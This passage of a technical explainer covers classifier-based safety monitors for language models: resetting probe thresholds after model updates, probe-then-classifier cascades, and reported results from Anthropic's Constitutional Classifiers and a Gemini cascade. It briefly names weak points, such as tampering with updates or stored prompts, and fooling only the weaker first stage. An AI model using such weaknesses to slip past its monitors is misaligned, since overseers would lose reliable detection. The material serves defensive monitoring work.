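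Safety training may be especially disruptive to probes. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on each of several datasets. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after training on Alpaca and to 21 times after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They suggest that safety training moves ordinary prompts towards the region the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run.

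### Checking and resetting the threshold

An operator can run a stored set of safe prompts through the updated model and count how many exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim compared this with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They called a change damaging if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. About two-thirds of the combinations met this definition.

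| Check after the update | Damaging changes caught | Other changes correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC down by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the mean and spread of safe scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored safe prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the safe scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC check uses criteria that Duan designed to find probes that no longer rank well. It needs labelled prompts of both classes and still misses nearly all the damage to the threshold. The other checks need only safe prompts. A general test for changed scores catches slightly more damage, but it raises an alert for almost half of the changes that did no damage.

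Directly counting the prompts above a strict threshold is error-prone because there are few of them. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% rate, ten exceed the threshold before the update. If the true rate then doubles, the expected count is 20, but random variation puts the actual count below 20 almost half the time. Storing more prompts would make the count more reliable.

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can choose a new threshold using the new scores for the same prompts. In the first phase, this brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons. Changing the threshold this way requires no new labels and leaves the probe unchanged. A guarantee for one particular threshold still requires the stricter rank rule from the previous section.

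Resetting the threshold also gives up the extra detections that came with the false alarms. In the worked example, the new threshold is $0.5 + 2.33 \times 1.2 \approx 3.30$, and recall falls from 68% back to 37%. For the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, recall fell from 79% to 35%, below the probe's 40% on the old model. An operator who resets the threshold should therefore measure recall again on labelled unsafe prompts.

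The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary safe prompts rose by only 17%, but it flagged the safe XSTest prompts, which are written to look like unsafe ones, 2.2 times as often as before. A stored set with few of these hard negatives would not reveal the problem, so it makes sense to keep a separate set of them and test the probe on it after every update.

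Without labels, the operator can set the threshold on recent traffic so that the classifier keeps flagging the same share of prompts. This works while the share of unsafe prompts stays constant. In Shire and Kim's tests, when that share rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, unsafe prompts made up most of the permitted flags, and the threshold rose so far that recall on the Aegis data fell to between 20% and 23%.

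A new threshold cannot repair a probe whose ranking has worsened. Duan repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that needed it by using unlabelled text to fit a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's. Operators still need to check the false-positive rate afterwards, because when Shire and Kim used one such map with the old threshold, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons of each phase. Their tests also showed that someone who can tamper with an update or the stored prompts can weaken detection, so operators need to protect both.

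## Passing flagged cases to a second, stronger classifier

Probes take little compute but miss many unsafe responses at a strict threshold, while larger classifiers may take too much compute to run on every response. A *cascade* runs a probe on every response and passes some of them to a larger classifier. Doctors test for HIV the same way, according to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*. They start with a test that misses few infections, then confirm the positives with a more specific test. It is acceptable for the second test to be expensive because few people need it.

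### Which cases to pass on

In the simplest design, the first stage clears every case that scores at or below a threshold and escalates the rest to the second stage, which makes every decision to block.

A cascade with two thresholds also lets the first stage flag the most suspicious cases. With $s_1$ the first score and thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases} \text{clear} & \text{if } s_1 \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the second classifier's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s_1 < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s_1 \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

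This avoids running the second classifier on obvious cases. But if a safe case scores above $\tau_2$, the second classifier can't correct the mistake.

Both designs discard the first score once a case reaches the second stage. A weighted combination keeps it and applies one threshold to $a s_1 + (1-a)s_2$. The two scores must be on comparable scales, such as log-odds. The table compares the designs on four invented cases, with $\tau_1 = 0$, $\tau_2 = 4$, $a = 0.55$ and a final threshold of 0.

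| First score | Second score | Clear or escalate | Two thresholds | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 1 | −2 | Clear | Clear | Clear (−0.35) |
| 3 | −2 | Clear | Clear | Flag (0.75) |
| 5 | −2 | Clear | Flag | Flag (1.85) |

In the top row, the second classifier would have flagged the case, but no design sends it there.

McKenzie and colleagues chose the cases differently in their work on high-stakes conversations. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. They report that this did better than either method alone at a range of compute budgets, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was close to the border between the classes. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, the same rule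 would mostly send the language model ordinary safe responses that don't need a second check.

### What the first threshold determines

Suppose the first stage clears or escalates, with recall $R_1$ and false-positive rate $F_1$. Let $R_2$ and $F_2$ be the second stage's rates *on the escalated cases*. The rates for the whole cascade are

$$R = R_1 R_2, \qquad F = F_1 F_2$$

Since $R_2$ is at most 1, the cascade's recall cannot exceed $R_1$. In the other two designs, the lower threshold caps recall in the same way.

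The first threshold also sets the cost. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per case and the base rate is $\pi$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2, \qquad e = \pi R_1 + (1-\pi) F_1$$

where $e$ is the share of cases escalated. When unsafe cases are rare, $e$ is almost equal to $F_1$, so the first stage's false alarms account for nearly all of the second stage's work.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are unsafe. The first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the second has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on the cases it receives.

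| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 86 | 50 | 136 |

The cascade's precision is 63%. If the second classifier had the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate on all traffic, running it alone would give 90 hits and 999 false alarms, a precision of 8%. By comparison, the cascade loses four or five hits, avoids about 950 false alarms, and runs the second classifier, which needs more compute, on only 5% of responses.

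The odds formula for precision gives the same answer. A cascade multiplies the stages' ratios of recall to false-positive rate (*Agentic Security*, 2026). Here the ratios are $95/5 = 19$ and $90/1 = 90$, and their product is 1,710. Multiplying this by the base-rate odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 1.71 to 1, or a precision of 63%.

A first stage with 95% recall at a 5% false-positive rate is hard to build, because it requires an AUROC of 0.99 if scores are normally distributed with equal variance. The next table uses the detector from the earlier sections, which has an AUROC of 0.92, as the first stage and keeps the second stage's rates unchanged.

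| First-stage recall | Responses escalated | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 5,100 | 57 | 50 | 54% |
| 84% | 15,900 | 76 | 158 | 32% |
| 95% | 36,200 | 86 | 361 | 19% |
| 99% | 62,800 | 89 | 627 | 12% |

To reach 95% recall, this first stage has to escalate more than a third of all traffic. If the first stage performs close to chance, a cascade saves almost no calls to the second stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade for grading the quality of answers, not their safety, that had to escalate between 92.3% and 100% of items to meet a target fixed in advance, even with well-calibrated confidence scores.

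### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 63% precision assumes that the second stage flags only 1% of the safe responses escalated to it. These are the safe responses that the first stage scored highest, so many of them are probably hard negatives. In the Gemini study, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the short hard negatives. At that rate, the second stage in the example would raise about 700 false alarms, and precision would fall to 11%.

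An operator should therefore measure the second stage on escalated cases. Under the rank rule described earlier, guaranteeing a 1% limit requires at least 299 safe escalated cases. If the first stage escalates 5% of safe responses, it has to process about 6,000 safe responses to produce that many.

If the only available rates come from all traffic, a correction for shared errors has to be added. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infectious disease in sheep, gives the formulas for two tests in series. With $R_2$ and $F_2$ now measured on all cases,

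$$R = R_1 R_2 + \text{cov}_u, \qquad F = F_1 F_2 + \text{cov}_s$$

The covariances $\text{cov}_u$ and $\text{cov}_s$ measure how much more often the two classifiers agree than they would by chance, on unsafe and safe cases respectively. They are zero if the classifiers' errors are independent within each class.

In the example, the second classifier would falsely flag 999 safe responses if it ran on all traffic. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the first stage escalates only 5% of those 999, which gives the 50 false alarms above. If it escalates half of them, there are about 500 false alarms and precision falls to roughly 15%. If it escalates all 999, along with all 90 unsafe responses that the second classifier can detect, the cascade performs exactly as well as the second classifier would alone, so it still uses far less compute but no longer improves precision.

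Overlap among the missed *unsafe* cases does less harm. If the five unsafe responses that the first stage misses are among the ten that the second would miss, the cascade catches 90 instead of 86, so the first stage does not lower recall. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* recommends trying a range of correlations when nobody has measured the actual one.

Precision can be worse than the second classifier's own if that classifier repeats the first stage's false alarms. In the extreme case, it flags all 4,995 escalated safe responses, and precision is below 2%. *Agentic Security* calls two stages that use the same model with different prompts "one detector with extra latency" and warns that they can repeat false alarms in this way.

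When both classifiers make the same errors, the accuracy gains from combining them shrink more than the cost savings do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that one set of cascades for grading answers gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, because both stages failed on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found large overlaps in errors, but its cascades matched the best language-model judge on seven sets of answers at 5.6% to 46.8% of the cost.

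### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for less compute-intensive ways to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as that from 1% to 10%.

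A linear probe with an exponential moving average over tokens performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the monitored model. A mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much. A classifier made by retraining only the monitored model's last layer performed nearly as well as a separate model that used 25% as much.

The researchers then used these detectors as first stages that either clear a prompt or escalate it to a full-size classifier, which uses as much compute as the monitored model. With the probe or the retrained layer in front, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of the full-size classifier alone, with no significant loss of performance. Under their assumptions, the probe uses 0.1% of the full-size classifier's compute and the retrained layer uses 4.25%. To stay below a tenth, a cascade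 can therefore escalate almost 10% of harmless prompts after the probe but less than 6% after the retrained layer. The probe was the better first stage when the compute budget was under 5% of the full-size classifier's.

Some cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a lenient first stage remove many of the second stage's false alarms but very few of its correct detections. They also suggest the two refinements described above, which are to let the first stage flag cases as well as clear them and to combine both stages in the final score.

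The compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. The study covered prompts, not responses. Nobody had tried to defeat these detectors. The researchers warn that an adversary only has to fool the weaker first stage of a cascade, because a prompt that the first stage clears never reaches the stronger model.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their selected probe cleared prompts that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the higher one, and passed the rest to a prompted Gemini model.

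A simple version of the rule defers every prompt within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. The researchers instead set the lower and upper thresholds independently. Their method starts by deferring every prompt to the language model, then returns prompts to the probe from the low or high end of the scores, whichever adds less error per call saved. This produces a curve of the lowest achievable error for each number of language model calls.

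On that curve, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper's main comparison reports the lowest error when about 8% of prompts are deferred, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. These figures may describe different points on the curve. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from deferred prompts. If those prompts are of average length, deferring 8% should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone, and one-fiftieth of the cost would correspond to deferring about 2%.

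Deferring more than the optimal number of prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level, even though the researchers did not count the cost of its reasoning.

These results are uncertain. Most points on the curve have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the thresholds for the plotted curve on the test data. They argue that this matters little because they varied only one parameter, but it can still make the curve look better than it would on new prompts. They also computed the intervals by approximating the cascade's error as a weighted average of the two classifiers' errors. When the probe, with an error of 2.64%, defers 8% of cases to Flash, with an error of 2.04%, that average is 2.59%. A weighted average can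 never be lower than both of its parts, so the approximation cannot show the cascade achieving a lower error than either classifier alone, which is what makes it useful.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's later system monitors both the prompt and the response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues began with the exchange classifier described earlier, which had replaced a pair of separate classifiers. They first put a smaller language model in front of it, which used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage. This first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. It accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it ran on every exchange. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 in that reduction came from updating the second-stage model and its software.

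Replacing the small language model with a linear probe removes most of the remaining computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The probe has to score a response while the model is writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would teach the probe to give that beginning a high score. The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each token $t$ by

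$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and $\tau$ here is a constant, not a threshold. In a harmful exchange, the low-scoring beginning then has almost no influence. In a harmless one, a single confident mistake dominates the loss.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With each detector's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the probe let through fewer harmful responses than the small language-model classifier and nearly as few as the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's did, and averaging the probe's scores with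 the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the best weights for this average on the same test exchanges, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

The final system escalates an exchange when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, then computes

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and the second classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means a system records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system's final verdict was to refuse 0.05% of queries, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated.

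The table compares all four versions. Every figure in it comes from Anthropic.

| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 test queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small, then larger language model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
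| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The widely quoted 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older pair. According to Anthropic, the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as Claude Opus 4 traffic. The final system also has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. Testers found one in 198,000 queries, and at the previous version's rate they would have found only 1.7.

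### Refusal rates and false-positive rates

In its announcement, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the share of *all* queries that the system refused. If $q$ is that share,

$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

so the refusal rate mixes correct refusals with false alarms. In 100,000 queries, 0.05% is 50 refusals. If all 50 queries were harmless, the false-positive rate is about 0.05% and precision is zero. If 40 were harmful, the false-positive rate is about 0.01% and precision is 80%. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the refusal rate is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which makes it useful evidence that the system rarely disturbs ordinary users. It gives no information about recall.

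A refusal rate also depends on who is using the service. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its original system, a drop of 87%. But its newer implementation of that design refused only 0.073% of production queries, which would make the drop 32%. The four systems did not all protect the same model or run at the same time, so some of the differences in the table may come from differences in traffic.

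Reviewers could label a sample of refused queries to separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. This would give the precision and, combined with the total number of queries, a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Recall is much harder to estimate, because reviewers would have to search for harmful exchanges among the 99.95% that the system allowed.
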